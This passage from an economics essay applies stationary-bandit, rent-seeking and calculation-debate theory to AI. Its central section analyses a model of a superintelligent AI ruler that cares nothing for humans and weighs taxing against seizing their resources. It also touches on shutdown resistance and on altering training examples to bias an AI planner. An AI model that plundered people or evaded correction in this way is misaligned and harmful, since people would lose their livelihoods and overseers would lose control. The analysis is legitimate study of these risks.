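It could also be too low, because dictators can exaggerate their countries' growth. Luis Martínez (2022) compared official figures with satellite measurements of light at night and estimated that autocracies overstate their annual growth by as much as 35 per cent. At that rate, a dictator whose economy grew by 4 per cent would report 5.4.

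## When the ruler no longer needs the subjects' work

Olson's stationary bandit protects farmers and builds roads because he taxes what people produce. If machines did most of the work, he could grow rich without his subjects and might lose his reason for looking after them. Several economists and AI researchers have recently made this argument about human rulers. The economist Henry Thompson has applied Olson's theory to an AI ruler and reached a more hopeful conclusion.

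### A ruler who owns machines

In the earlier example of the autocrat, let income be Y = 2a × √G × (1 − T), where a is the subjects' productivity and, as before, G is spending on public goods and T is the tax rate. The earlier figures correspond to a = 8. The autocrat's best tax rate is still 50 per cent, which raises a√G/2 in revenue. His surplus, a√G/2 − G, is largest when he spends a²/16 on public goods.

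Suppose machines can now do most of what people do, and the subjects' productivity, a, falls from 8 to 2. The ruler cuts public goods from 4 to 0.25, and his subjects keep 0.5 instead of 8. If he had still spent 4, they would have kept 2. Their productivity falls by three-quarters, but their income falls by fifteen-sixteenths because he also cuts the public goods that their remaining work depends on.

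The ruler's own wealth does not change this. Even if his machines earn him 100 a year, he spends 0.25 on public goods, because any further spending would cost more than it brought back in tax. If his machines earned 100 and his subjects stayed as productive as before, he would still spend 4, even though their taxes would be only about 7 per cent of his income. In this model, the ruler's spending depends on how much people's work adds to his revenue, not on its share of the economy.

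Subjects also do better if the machines need the same public goods. If the machines earn the ruler 6√G, he spends 12.25 on them, and subjects with a productivity of 2 keep 3.5. But this benefit is limited to public goods that machines also use, such as ports and power lines. Income from machines gives the ruler no reason to pay for schools.

Machines could also strengthen Tyler Cowen's objection that a settled ruler may resist reform because he fears a revolt. Suppose better schools would bring the ruler an extra 4 a year but raise his yearly chance of being overthrown by one percentage point. If staying in power is worth 100 to him, the added risk is an expected loss of 1 a year, so he builds the schools. If machines raise the value of staying in power to 1,000, the expected loss rises to 10 and he doesn't build them. So machines could make a ruler neglect his subjects even if their work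 was as valuable as before.

### Why elites shared power

Carvalho (2025) argues in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* that owners of capital have always depended on workers. Feudal lords specialised in violence and could not grow their own food. Industrialists needed healthy and educated workers, which gave them a reason to support public schools and health care. If AI systems and robots could replace workers, elites would have "no material interest" in the rest of the population.

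Carvalho gives the example of a family that owns a car factory. Today the family sells cars and uses the profits to buy food and hire cooks and cleaners. The government taxes the profits, the wages and the purchases. If the factory instead made robots that farmed the family's land and cleaned its house, there would be no sales or wages to tax. He presents this future as a tail risk, meaning an unlikely but very bad outcome.

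*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes a slower version of the process, in which AI systems take over the work that citizens do for the state, such as generating tax revenue and staffing the security forces and the legal system. As AI systems produce more of a country's output, its government has less reason to invest in people's skills and more reason to look after the AI systems and the profits they generate.

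*AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) models part of this shift in the European Union, where governments tax labour more heavily than capital. In its main scenario, automation raises value added by 12 per cent but moves income towards capital. Further automation of public services puts more strain on public finances in 25 of the 27 member states. Governments could respond by taxing capital more, but they would then depend more on the owners of the machines.

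*Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026) reviews research on why elites agreed to share power. One reason was that rulers needed mass armies, and most European laws on universal suffrage date from around major wars. Another was that educated workers became more valuable. But von Knebel points out that a single factory owner had little to gain from public schools, since the benefits took decades to arrive and went to every employer. Only someone with an encompassing interest would gain much from educating everyone. Automated weapons would reduce the need for soldiers, and AI systems could reduce the need for educated workers.

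Carvalho and von Knebel disagree about how much elites feared revolution. Carvalho follows Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who argued that European elites extended the vote to prevent unrest. Von Knebel doubts that fear of unrest was the main cause, partly because countries where more citizens own guns are not noticeably more democratic. This evidence is weak because crowds and strikers can threaten a government without guns. The disagreement matters because people whose work has lost its value may still be able to revolt.

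AI could weaken that threat too. Carvalho cites research by Martin Beraja and colleagues, who found that local governments in China bought facial-recognition systems after unrest and that the purchases helped quell it. *AI Behavioral Science* (2025) mentions a model by Acemoglu and co-authors in which automation and repression are complements, so more of one makes the other more worthwhile. But von Knebel notes that rebels may also get autonomous weapons.

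### What oil-rich states suggest

Writers on AI often compare it to oil because oil gives a government a large income that depends very little on its citizens' work. The governments of Saudi Arabia and Oman have spent a great deal of oil money on health care, schools and public jobs. *Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on AI use, is wrong about both countries when it claims that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty because their governments have no reason to look after them.

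In *From Rents to Welfare*, Eibl and Hertog (2024) argue that some oil-rich states are more generous than others because rulers who face subversive movements use welfare to win over the population. They studied Oman in the 1960s and 1970s, during a rebellion in its southern province of Dhofar, and then tested their explanation on data from around the world. So a ruler who does not need people's work may still pay for their loyalty. Von Knebel similarly thinks that elites in an automated economy might provide basic services, as the Gulf states do, and that such autocracies could be the most stable of all because they would be popular.

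This protection lasts only while buying loyalty costs less than repression. Suppose a ruler can prevent a revolt by spending either 50 on welfare or 80 on police. He chooses welfare, but if machines cut the cost of policing to 10, he switches to repression and saves 40. Oil states have not yet fully faced this choice because they still need people to serve as police and soldiers.

Researchers also disagree about whether oil keeps autocrats in power. Some find that it has done so only since about 1980, after governments in developing countries took over income that had previously gone to foreign oil companies. Von Knebel suggests that oil also helps autocrats because owners of an oil field cannot move it abroad to avoid taxes, so they have more to fear from voters who want redistribution. Data centres are also hard to move, though the software they run is not.

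Business owners may instead look after people because they need customers. Saint-Paul's *Artificial Intelligence, the Collapse of Consumer Society, and Oligarchy* (2025) models an economy in which AI replaces all skilled workers and the middle class disappears. Owners whose products only a prosperous population can afford may then support a basic income or limits on AI. Owners who sell necessities do not need a middle class, and if policy goes to the highest bidders, they can block redistribution altogether. A single ruler who owned every firm would have even less reason to support a basic income, because he would be giving people money to buy his own goods.

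### Thompson's model of an AI ruler

*Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson 2026) starts from an AI system that is far more capable than any human and gives no weight to human welfare. An AI system that cared about people for its own reasons would not need the incentives Thompson describes. His AI's goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It needs zinc that people own, and it can either buy the zinc or steal it.

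In the first version of the model, people can punish theft, for example by cutting off the AI's electricity. They do so only if they would lose less from punishing the AI than from the theft, and if the AI expects to be punished, it buys the zinc instead. In the second version, the AI is too strong to punish, but people can move some of their zinc production to a rival AI that takes less. A sufficiently patient AI then takes little enough each year that they stay.

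The third version has a single AI and no escape, as in Olson's theory. The AI can seize everything at once and get S this year, but people then produce less, and it gets only s in each later year. Or it can tax them and get T every year, where T is now an amount instead of a rate. Its discount factor δ is the value it puts on next year's income as a fraction of this year's. Taxing is worth T/(1 − δ) in total and seizing is worth S + δs/(1 − δ), so the AI taxes if

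δ ≥ (S − T)/(S − s).

If S is 100, T is 40 and s is 10, the AI taxes as long as δ is at least 0.67. At a δ of 0.9, taxing is worth 400 and seizing is worth 190. But if T falls to 12, because people's work has become less productive while their land and mines are worth as much as before, the AI taxes only if δ is at least 0.98. At 0.9, taxing is worth only 120, so the AI seizes everything.

Thompson expects a digital AI to be very patient because it has no natural lifespan. But a ruler's patience also depends on how likely it is to keep power. An AI that valued future income fully, but had a 10 per cent chance each year of losing power to a newer system, would act as if δ were 0.9. It would go on taxing with T at 40 unless the yearly risk rose above a third, but with T at 12 it would seize everything at a risk of just over 2 per cent.

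Some safety researchers have proposed giving AI systems short-term goals to make them less likely to seek power or resist being shut down. Thompson warns that this could backfire, since an impatient AI has more reason to plunder. His warning applies to an AI that already has the power to plunder, and these researchers hope to prevent AI systems from gaining that power.

The fourth version gives the AI only one chance to take anything. If people produce a surplus, the AI steals it, so they produce only what they need for themselves. The AI can then get more zinc only by paying in advance. If zinc is worth 20 to it and the best other use of its time is worth 15, it pays as long as it values income in the next period at 75 per cent or more of income now. People deliver the zinc they promised because otherwise the AI would take what little they have. Thompson borrowed this idea from Peter Leeson's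 study of trade with bandits in west central Africa before colonial rule. By the model's payoffs, people who are paid in advance do better than people whom the AI taxes, although Thompson describes this case as the bleakest of the four.

Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people cannot punish the AI, they cannot leave, and the AI is impatient. People can still be very badly off when that outcome is avoided. He accepts that his third version also describes slavery, since an owner who wants many years of work from slaves has a reason to feed them and keep them healthy, but not to free them.

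### Whether human work stays worth taxing

The last three versions of the model assume that people produce something the AI wants. A rival AI would not compete for people whose work was worthless, and people could not put pressure on an AI by refusing to do work it could do itself. Thompson defends this assumption with the theory of comparative advantage, which says that two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at producing everything.

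Suppose an AI can use an hour of computing to make 10 units of zinc or to do engineering work worth 100. For each unit of zinc it makes, it gives up engineering work worth 10. A person who makes one unit an hour lets the AI do that engineering instead, even though the AI makes zinc ten times as fast. Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, a post by the economist Noah Smith, uses similar reasoning to argue that people could always have well-paid jobs, however good AI becomes. But he stresses that this is possible, not certain.

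Comparative advantage does not determine how much human work will be worth. If the AI builds more computers until the best remaining use of an hour of computing is worth only 10, making a unit of zinc uses computing worth 1, so an hour of human work is worth only 1. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo 2025) shows more generally that once AI can do every kind of work, nobody can earn more than it would cost to do their work with computers.

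Restrepo also explains why AI systems would not leave some essential jobs to people. If they did, the output of those jobs would stay fixed while everything else grew, and the shortage would hold back the whole economy. So AI systems eventually do every kind of work that growth depends on. People can still do some of this work, and they may keep other work that the economy can grow without, such as live performance. But labour's share of national income falls towards zero. By his figures, all human brains together perform fewer than 10²⁸ operations a second, while computers might eventually perform 10⁵⁴.

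A falling share alone does not remove a ruler's reason to invest in people, as the example of the autocrat with machines showed. Restrepo even finds that if computing and human skill were the only scarce resources, total wages would be at least as high as before AI. If wages were lower, people could do better by setting up a zone without AI and working as they do now. This is encouraging for Thompson, but the argument holds only if nobody stops them or takes the zone's land.

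Some kinds of human work may also last longer than others. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) extends Restrepo's model to include the possibility that physical work needs far more computing than mathematics or logic does. People could then go on doing essential physical work for a long time, and labour would keep a positive share of income, which would benefit workers like Thompson's zinc miners. By contrast, *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that people's remaining advantages, such as checking AI systems' work, are provisional and may belong to fewer and fewer experts. A ruler who needed only those experts would have no encompassing interest in everyone else.

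The greatest difficulty is that people need land and energy, which machines can also use. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, argues that competition for these resources could push wages below the cost of staying alive. He gives this a probability of about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. He points out that people could still live on dividends or welfare payments. However, a selfish ruler could take these away as easily as their land.

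Suppose a person produces zinc worth 10 a year and lives off land that machines could use to produce 30. A trading partner who cannot take the land gains by buying the zinc, but a ruler who can take the land gains more by doing so. In David Ricardo's original example of comparative advantage, England does best by buying Portuguese wine only because it cannot take over the vineyards.

Thompson's model leaves this possibility out by assuming that the AI gets less each year after a seizure than it would from taxation. That assumption makes sense if only people can work the mines. But if the AI could run them with machines and get 50 a year, instead of 40 from taxing people, it would gain from seizing the mines no matter how patient it was. A more patient AI would gain even more, because it would put more value on the extra 10 in every later year.

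Thompson briefly considers an AI that needs nothing from people but harms them as a side effect, for example through pollution. He suggests that people might pay it to do less damage, and that they would be willing to pay more if the damage were greater. But an AI that needs nothing from people has little reason to accept their payment.

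## Lobbying, capture and the contest over an AI planner's goals

Thompson's AI ruler pursues paperclips and gives no weight to human welfare. An AI planner, meaning an AI system with authority to set policy or allocate resources for a whole society, might instead pursue whatever goal its makers trained into it. Such a planner might be impossible to bribe, but anyone who stood to gain or lose from its decisions would have a reason to influence its makers. Economists have studied similar contests over tariffs, licences and monopolies since the 1960s.

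### What it costs to win a favour

The earlier monopolist caused a loss to society of 800 by selling 40 units at a price of 60 each, instead of 80 units at their cost of 20 each. Economists left the monopolist's profit of 1,600 out of this loss because it only moved money from buyers to the monopolist. Two studies that counted this way put the loss from monopoly in the United States at 0.07 and 0.01 per cent of national product. Tullock (2003), in *The Origin Rent-Seeking Concept*, recalls that these figures seemed almost impossibly small, given how many economists had denounced monopoly.

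Gordon Tullock argued in his 1967 article *The Welfare Costs of Tariffs, Monopolies, and Theft* that firms spend money to get monopolies. A firm that can earn an extra $100 by shutting out its rivals will pay up to $99 to do it, and its accounts will then show a gain of only $1. If the $99 goes on lobbying for a law against new competitors, the lobbyists' work produces nothing that anyone can consume. Tullock compared this to theft. The stolen money only changes hands, but the thief's time and tools and the owner's locks are a real cost. Hillman and Long (2017), in *Rent Seeking*, add that this cost arises before anyone knows which thief will succeed, so it includes the efforts of those who get nothing.

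Three journals rejected Tullock's article, two of them on the grounds that it was wrong. George Stigler, writing for the third, told him that the ideas were already well known.

Anne Krueger introduced the term "rent seeking" in *The Political Economy of the Rent-Seeking Society* (1974). A rent is income that someone gets from a privilege and could not earn in an open market. Rent seeking means spending resources to obtain such a privilege instead of producing something of value. Krueger studied countries that limited imports by licence, which made the licences valuable. Where governments gave licences in proportion to factory capacity, firms built capacity they did not need. Where every applicant got an equal share, too many small importers set up in business. Where officials decided case by case, firms moved to the capital, hired officials' relatives or paid bribes. Krueger pointed out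 that bribery wastes resources as well as transferring money, because people compete for the jobs that attract bribes, for example by staying in education longer or remaining unemployed while they wait for a post.

Krueger estimated that rents in India came to 7.3 per cent of national income in 1964, mostly from import licences. For Turkey in 1968, she put the rents from import licences alone at about 15 per cent of national product. She called both figures rough. For Turkey, she assumed that wholesalers needed a markup of 50 per cent to cover their ordinary costs. A markup of 100 per cent would have given about 7.5 per cent. Mohammad and Whalley (1984), in *Rent Seeking in India*, included controls on capital, goods and labour markets, and estimated rents at 30 to 45 per cent of India's national product in 1980–81. All these figures measure what the privileges were worth, which equals the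 waste only if people spent that much on winning them.

### How much of the prize rivals use up

Tullock published a model in 1980 that shows when they would. Each of n rivals spends money to win a prize worth V, and a rival's chance of winning is its share of the total spending, as in a raffle. If rival i spends xᵢ and everyone together spends X, the rival expects to gain Vxᵢ/X − xᵢ. It goes on spending until another pound adds only a pound to the expected prize, which happens when V(X − xᵢ)/X² = 1. If the rivals are all alike, each spends

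x = (n − 1)V/n².

Four rivals for a prize of 100 therefore spend 18.75 each, or 75 in total. Each has a one in four chance of winning, worth 25, and so expects a net gain of 6.25. If all four halved their spending, their chances would stay the same and they would waste half as much, but any one of them could then gain by spending more. Hillman and Ursprung (2016) calculate in *Where are the Rent Seekers?* that two rivals use up half the prize and ten use up 90 per cent of it. If the biggest spender is certain to win, rather than just most likely to, even two rivals use up the whole prize on average.

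In the monopoly example, four firms competing for the profit of 1,600 would spend 1,200 in total. That raises the cost of the monopoly to society from 800 to 2,000.

### How industries capture their regulators

Stigler later became famous for a related argument, made in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry" and operates mainly for its benefit. Economists call it regulatory capture when a regulator serves the industry it is supposed to regulate. Stigler's article never uses the phrase, as Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*.

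Stigler thought that industries most want the state to protect them from new competitors. American oil import quotas cost consumers about $5 billion a year, although a cash subsidy of $2.5 billion would have been just as attractive to the industry. The refiners preferred quotas because a subsidy would have drawn in new firms to share it. The board that regulated airlines had not let in a new trunk airline since 1938. Railways also used state power against lorries. Texas and Louisiana limited lorries to loads of 7,000 pounds if they served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the trains, but allowed 14,000 pounds if they served only one.

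ProMarket (2021) traces Stigler's explanation to Mancur Olson's idea that small groups organise more easily than large ones. Hillman and Ursprung quantify this advantage by modelling a contest between two groups. Each member decides alone how much to contribute, and benefits from the group's victory even without contributing. If victory is worth v₁ to each member of the first group and v₂ to each member of the second, the first group wins with probability v₁/(v₁ + v₂), regardless of either group's size. Suppose a rule would bring ten firms £1 million each and cost ten million buyers £2 each. The buyers would lose £20 million, twice what the firms would gain, but would have only about a 1 in 500,000 chance of defeating the rule.

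This makes capture look almost inevitable, but another ProMarket article argues that Stigler overclaimed. Two of his best examples were airlines and trucking, which Congress deregulated within about a decade. In *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation*, Peltzman (1976) turned Stigler's argument into a formal model and found that politics also limits how much the winners get, because a bigger transfer provokes more opposition.

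For example, suppose a politician sets the monopolist's price. She gains one unit of support for every pound of profit and loses two-thirds of a unit for every pound the price rise costs buyers. She will raise the price from £20 to £40, but not to the £60 that the monopolist wants. Going from £40 to £41 would add £39 to profit but cost buyers £59.50, so she would lose slightly more support than she would gain. The monopolist makes a profit of £1,200 instead of £1,600.

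Sam Peltzman has since moved further from Stigler's position. According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), he accepts that a safety rule can be worthwhile and still protect large firms. The drug trials that American regulators require are easier for large companies to afford than for small ones, and many small banks closed because of the costs of the 2010 financial reforms. The same could be true of safety rules for AI. Evidence that a rule benefits the biggest developers would not show that the rule was bad or that they had lobbied for it.

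### Why lobbies spend so little

In 1972 Tullock noticed that candidates in the United States spent only about $200 million on campaigns, although government decisions were worth hundreds of billions, which was a problem for his own theory. In *Why is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (2003), Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder found the same gap in data for 2000. Defence firms and people associated with them gave $13.2 million to candidates and parties, while the government bought $134 billion of goods and services from the industry. Even if only 5 per cent of that was profit, the profit was about 500 times the donations. Legal limits do not explain the gap, because few donors came near them, and 40 per cent of the 500 largest companies did not have a committee for making donations.

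Ansolabehere and colleagues concluded that most donors give because they enjoy taking part in politics, not because they expect a return. In the earlier research they reviewed, only one study in four supported the popular idea that donations buy legislators' votes. But campaign donations are only part of what rent seekers spend, because firms also pay lobbyists and offer jobs to officials who retire.

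Tullock's own two explanations were that members of a lobby leave the spending to each other, and that politicians have to hide favours from voters, which makes the favours worth less to the people who get them. A city that wants to reward its bus drivers cannot just hand them money, so it runs buses on routes that almost nobody uses. The drivers gain less than they would from cash and have less reason to lobby, but taxpayers also have to pay for the buses.

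Low spending on lobbying is not evidence of low influence, as the contest between the ten firms and the ten million buyers shows. By Hillman and Ursprung's formula, the two sides together spend v₁v₂/(v₁ + v₂), which is about £2. The firms win a rule worth £10 million for almost nothing because hardly anyone opposes them. Spending is unlikely to be that low in practice.

Tullock's restraints depend on the political system. Hillman and Ursprung expect more rent seeking under an autocrat, who can reward individuals openly, than in a democracy, where lobbies are usually groups and politicians answer to voters. They cite Roger Congleton's argument that a single ruler attracts more rent seeking than a committee does. The evidence is mostly country case studies, because governments rarely collect data on the favours they sell. Some researchers have instead counted the lawyers, golf courses and expensive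 restaurants in capital cities. Hillman and Long argue that in economies without markets, people can gain only by pleasing whoever makes the decisions. An AI planner that allocated most of a country's resources would put people in a similar position, except that they would have to please the people who control the planner.

### What there is to win from an AI planner

Someone has to write an AI planner's objective, train the system to follow it, and revise it when circumstances change. In the first planner example, doubling one person's weight raised their share of the 15 units from 7.5 to 12, a gain of 4.5. If the planner were dividing £15 billion between two regions in the same way, doubling one region's weight would gain that region £4.5 billion. Four equal rivals for a prize of that size would spend about £3.4 billion in total. If the planner controlled ten times as much money, their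 spending would also be ten times higher.

A planner that never took bribes could make the contest worse. Suppose a corrupt official promises a favour worth 100 but delivers it only half the time. The promise is then worth 50 on average, and four rivals use up 37.5 competing for it. A planner that always follows its objective delivers the full 100 to whoever gets the objective changed, so the same rivals use up 75.

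Making the objective hard to change would not necessarily reduce the waste. Suppose control of the weights is worth 100 a year for 20 years. If four rivals compete every year, together they use up 75 a year, or 1,500 in total. If they compete once and the winner keeps control, the prize is 2,000 and they again use up 1,500, ignoring interest. But with a single contest, the result binds everyone for 20 years.

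In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Calculation*, Robert Gmeiner and Mario Harper apply public choice to this situation more fully. They start from the old objection that a central planner could never gather and process enough information to run an economy. They think smartphones, sensors and computing power seriously weaken this objection, though they do not think AI has fully answered it. For them, the main remaining question is who controls the planner, which makes socialism with AI "more of a public choice issue" than a problem of calculation.

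They expect power to move from elected officials to programmers. Suppose a government tells its AI planner to improve health. Someone must decide whether it should pay hundreds of thousands of dollars for cancer drugs that extend a dying patient's life by two or three months. A planner told to preserve life will buy the drugs, while one told to get the most health from each dollar will spend the money on other patients. Politicians are unlikely to settle every case like this, so programmers will settle many of them when they write the objective and its limits. The politicians will have to rely on the programmers to explain what the system is doing, and may have to answer to voters for decisions they do not control.

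People who supply the planner's data would also have power over the planner. Gmeiner and Harper mention motorists who put mannequins in their passenger seats to use carpool lanes. A factory manager who wants more steel could similarly exaggerate the factory's needs. Gmeiner and Harper argue that misleading the planner would be the only way left to get ahead under a comprehensive plan, so the people most likely to do it would be those who would have started businesses in a market.

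In the pollution tax example, suppose an AI planner sets the tax to maximise total surplus, and buyers of the product convince it that each unit does 10 of damage when the true figure is 20. The planner then sets the tax at 10 instead of 20. Total surplus falls by 50, but the buyers gain about 483, including their share of the revenue. They would therefore be willing to spend up to about 483 on misleading the planner, almost ten times the loss to society.

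Gmeiner and Harper's argument is theoretical and strongest against a planner that runs the whole economy. A planner that only set pollution taxes would leave people plenty of ways to earn a living without deceiving it. Gmeiner and Harper also describe an objective that programmers write as a formula, but developers of current AI systems mostly shape behaviour through training. The people who choose training examples and judge answers therefore have some of the discretion that they give to programmers.

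### Who writes the rules for AI systems now

No AI system plans an economy, but developers already write documents setting out how their systems should behave. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its document, the Model Spec, around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It also dropped much of the detailed guidance on style. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI explained that more capable models need to use judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation. Models are supposed to serve what people value, but within firm boundaries that OpenAI sets.

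Anthropic has a similar document, which it calls a constitution, on how its model Claude should act and why. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues reported that training older Claude models on documents about the constitution helped reduce misbehaviour.

A company that writes rules for its own product is not engaged in regulatory capture, and its customers can go to a competitor. People governed by an AI planner could not switch to another, so changing its governing document would be more like amending a country's constitution. OpenAI's move from detailed guidance to broad values would give a lobby fewer specific rules to fight over, but more to gain from influencing the people who decide, during training, what "care" or "harm" means in a particular case.

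Developers also help to write the laws that will govern them. On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, safety advocates thought it weaker than the main bill before Congress. Anthropic's bill would not require model evaluators to have a licence, would let the government block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and would override some state laws. Anthropic said it would rewrite the wording on state laws, which it called "not precise enough".

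Stigler would not have been surprised to find a company drafting its own regulation, but the bill only partly fits his theory. Making it hard for the government to block a model would help Anthropic's competitors as much as Anthropic, and would not keep new firms out. The reaction to the leak fits Tullock's account better, because the proposal became harder to defend once people could read it. Congress may also need developers' help because they know their systems better than legislators do, but this gap in knowledge also makes it harder for legislators to tell when the advice is self-serving.

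Research on capture in AI regulation is still mostly about how it might happen. Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). Fifteen mentioned companies' influence over which issues policymakers consider, 13 mentioned direct advocacy, and 10 mentioned influence over academics. The experts worried mainly that capture would produce weak rules, no rules, or rules that favoured some goals over others. Researchers can use interviews like these to decide what to look for, but not to measure how often companies succeed.

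The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market advocacy group in Washington, worries about the opposite outcome. In *Welcome to the Machine*, a paper for the group, Crews (2026) criticises industrial policy proposals that OpenAI published in April 2026. He argues that grants, partnerships and incentive programmes favour selected firms and are prone to capture, and that reporting requirements would burden small developers most. The institute's *Misalignment by design* adds that AI is too politically attractive for governments and their allies to leave alone.

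Crews's point about small developers agrees with Peltzman's evidence on banks and drug companies. But Crews's group opposes most regulation of business, so its prediction that AI rules will fail is not independent evidence. Its preferred policy of no AI-specific rules would also suit many developers, and a lobby gains as much from politics by blocking a useful rule as by getting a harmful one passed.

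### Whether AI could weaken lobbies instead

AI might also make rent seeking harder. An April 2026 article on the free-market website Econlib starts from the argument in Olson's later book, *The Rise and Decline of Nations*, that stable countries gradually fill up with interest groups that slow their growth. Its example is Germany's tax law, which is so complicated that many people pay advisers, who then have a reason to oppose simplifying it. If AI can do the work for a fraction of the price, the advisers will earn less and have less money for lobbying, which may make reform possible. But the article also predicts that the advisers will fight back first, for example by asking the government to reject any AI-prepared tax return that a certified professional has not approved.

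Tullock's model suggests that this fight could be expensive. Suppose the complicated law is worth 100 a year to advisers, and AI would reduce that to 20. A rule requiring human approval would restore the other 80, so it would be worth almost as much to them as the complicated law was. Advisers have most to gain from lobbying when AI threatens their income but has not yet reduced it much. Cheap AI advice could also weaken the demand for reform, since people who can file a complicated return for £5 have little reason to campaign for a simpler one.

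AI could make lobbying cheaper, but in Tullock's model that would not reduce the waste. If a lobbying letter costs half as much, each rival sends twice as many and spends the same amount. If lower costs also attract new rivals, and their number rises from four to ten, their total spending rises from 75 to 90 per cent of the prize's value.

In the most hopeful case, AI helps large groups to organise. If it let the ten million buyers act as one group with £20 million at stake, against the ten firms acting as one group with £10 million at stake, the buyers would win two times in three instead of almost never. The results would be fairer, but the two sides would spend a total of about £6.7 million on lobbying instead of £2.

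AI could also help expose favours that survive because nobody looks for them. A journalist could use it to compare a country's tariffs with a list of political donors, or to find bus routes that hardly anyone uses. An AI planner's objective would be harder to check this way. If someone altered a few thousand training examples so that the planner gave more weight to one industry, the published document would not change.

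## What a planner can know

An AI planner with exactly the objective its citizens wanted would still need facts to act on. Finding the efficient pollution tax in the earlier example took only a few lines of arithmetic because the example supplied the cost of production, the buyers' demand and the damage from each unit. A real planner has to collect such facts from millions of people, some of whom could not put what they know into words. It also has to learn what people want, even when some of them would gain by lying about it. It then has to compute the best plan, and faster computers help mainly with this last step.

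### Computing the plan

The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises started the socialist calculation debate in 1920. *The Socialist Calculation Debate* (Boettke, Candela and Truitt, 2024) explains his reasoning. If the state owns every mine and factory, nobody trades steel or machines, so these goods have no market prices. Without prices, nobody can tell which of the many workable ways of making something is the least wasteful. Platinum might make better railway tracks than steel, but its price deters railway companies from using it.

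The Polish economist Oskar Lange replied in the 1930s that a planning board could set prices itself, raising them for goods that ran short and cutting them for goods that piled up. In a chapter published posthumously in 1967, he wrote that a computer could solve the whole economy's equations in under a second, and he called the market "a computing device of the pre-electronic age".

*Cybersocialism and the Future of the Socialist Calculation Debate* (Dapprich and Greenwood 2024) defends a modern version of this idea. With the standard method, doubling the number of products makes the calculation take about eight times as long. The computer scientist Paul Cockshott designed a method for which doubling the number of products only slightly more than doubles the time. He projected that a supercomputer could plan five years of production for 200 million products in 22 minutes. So far researchers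 have computed such plans only for small test economies, and Dapprich's own model sets targets for whole sectors instead of individual firms. But a lack of computing power now looks like a weak argument against planning.

A computed plan also yields shadow prices. If one more tonne of steel would let the economy make goods worth 30 more, steel has a shadow price of 30. A factory manager who knows how to save a tonne of steel by using labour worth 20 can see that the change is worthwhile, even if the planner doesn't know the method. Dapprich and Greenwood argue that shadow prices could guide people with local knowledge much as market prices do. They leave open why a manager who does not own the factory would make the effort.

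### Moving local knowledge to the centre

Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, thought the main difficulty was knowledge rather than computation. If one mind had all the facts, he wrote, finding the best use of resources would be purely a matter of logic, but no single mind ever has them. One person knows of an idle machine, and a shipper knows which steamers are sailing half empty. Such facts change daily, and statistics lose them by lumping together things that differ in quality or location. Prices let people act on these facts without reporting them to anyone. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and users all over the world use less tin, although hardly any of them have heard of the mine.

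AI may make this knowledge easier to move. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, model a headquarters and two local managers, such as the managers of two cafés in a chain. Each manager can put effort into learning what local customers like. No contract can specify this effort in advance, so the three bargain over the proceeds afterwards. Each receives what they would add, on average, if the three joined the business one at a time in random order.

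Suppose an extra day of one manager's effort is worth £60 if she works with headquarters and £12 if she runs her own café alone. Half the time she joins before headquarters and adds only what she can earn alone. One time in six she joins after headquarters but before the other manager. Otherwise she joins last, and what she adds does not depend on who owns the cafés. If she owns her café, the extra day brings her £12/2 + £60/6 = £16, plus her return from joining last. If headquarters owns both cafés, she can earn nothing alone and gets only £60/6 = £10 plus that same return, so she makes less effort.

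Headquarters gains nothing from owning the other café until that café's manager joins, because only she knows how to run it well. So when managers cannot transfer their knowledge, local ownership produces more in total, as Hayek's argument suggests.

Now suppose AI can record what both managers know, so that headquarters can own the knowledge along with the cafés. Coordinating the two cafés multiplies the value of the manager's effort by λ, and her extra day brings her £10λ instead of £10. This beats the £16 from owning her café if λ is more than 1.6. If α is the share of her effort's value that she could earn alone, which is a fifth here, central ownership is certain to be better when

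λ > 1 + 3α.

The proportional gain from coordination must be more than three times the share the manager could earn alone. The factor of three comes from the bargaining, in which working alone counts three times as much as working with headquarters alone. If the manager could earn nothing by herself, any gain from coordination would be enough. Central ownership can still be better when this condition fails, because headquarters has more reason to invest in cafés it owns.

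AI also lets headquarters keep track of more cafés at once. With a hundred similar cafés and α still at one fifth, λ has to exceed about 2.4 if headquarters can keep track of only half of them, but only 1.2 if it can keep track of them all.

Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, objects that knowledge could also move from the centre to local decision-makers. A café chain's headquarters knows a lot about marketing and supply, while many local decisions follow the franchise manual. With AI, a café owner could forecast demand as well as the chain does, and might no longer need the chain. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that this could happen but expect the centre to keep its advantage where local decisions depend heavily on each other.

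Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's evidence comes mostly from retailing. In the 1980s the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies used software to tell each shop when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. The four largest American retailers had less than 15 per cent of the market in the 1970s and now have over 40 per cent. But even the largest retailer buys its supplies at market prices, and it loses money to its rivals if it centralises too much. Someone planning a whole economy would have neither market prices nor competitors as a guide. Goldfarb also doubts that a model of a firm can support sweeping conclusions about Hayek and command economies.

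### Knowledge that nobody has yet

A planner can collect only knowledge that somebody already has. Boettke and Candela (2023) argue in *On the feasibility of technosocialism* that better computing cannot replace competition, because competition is a process of discovery. In their view, some of the knowledge a planner needs arises only when people trade.

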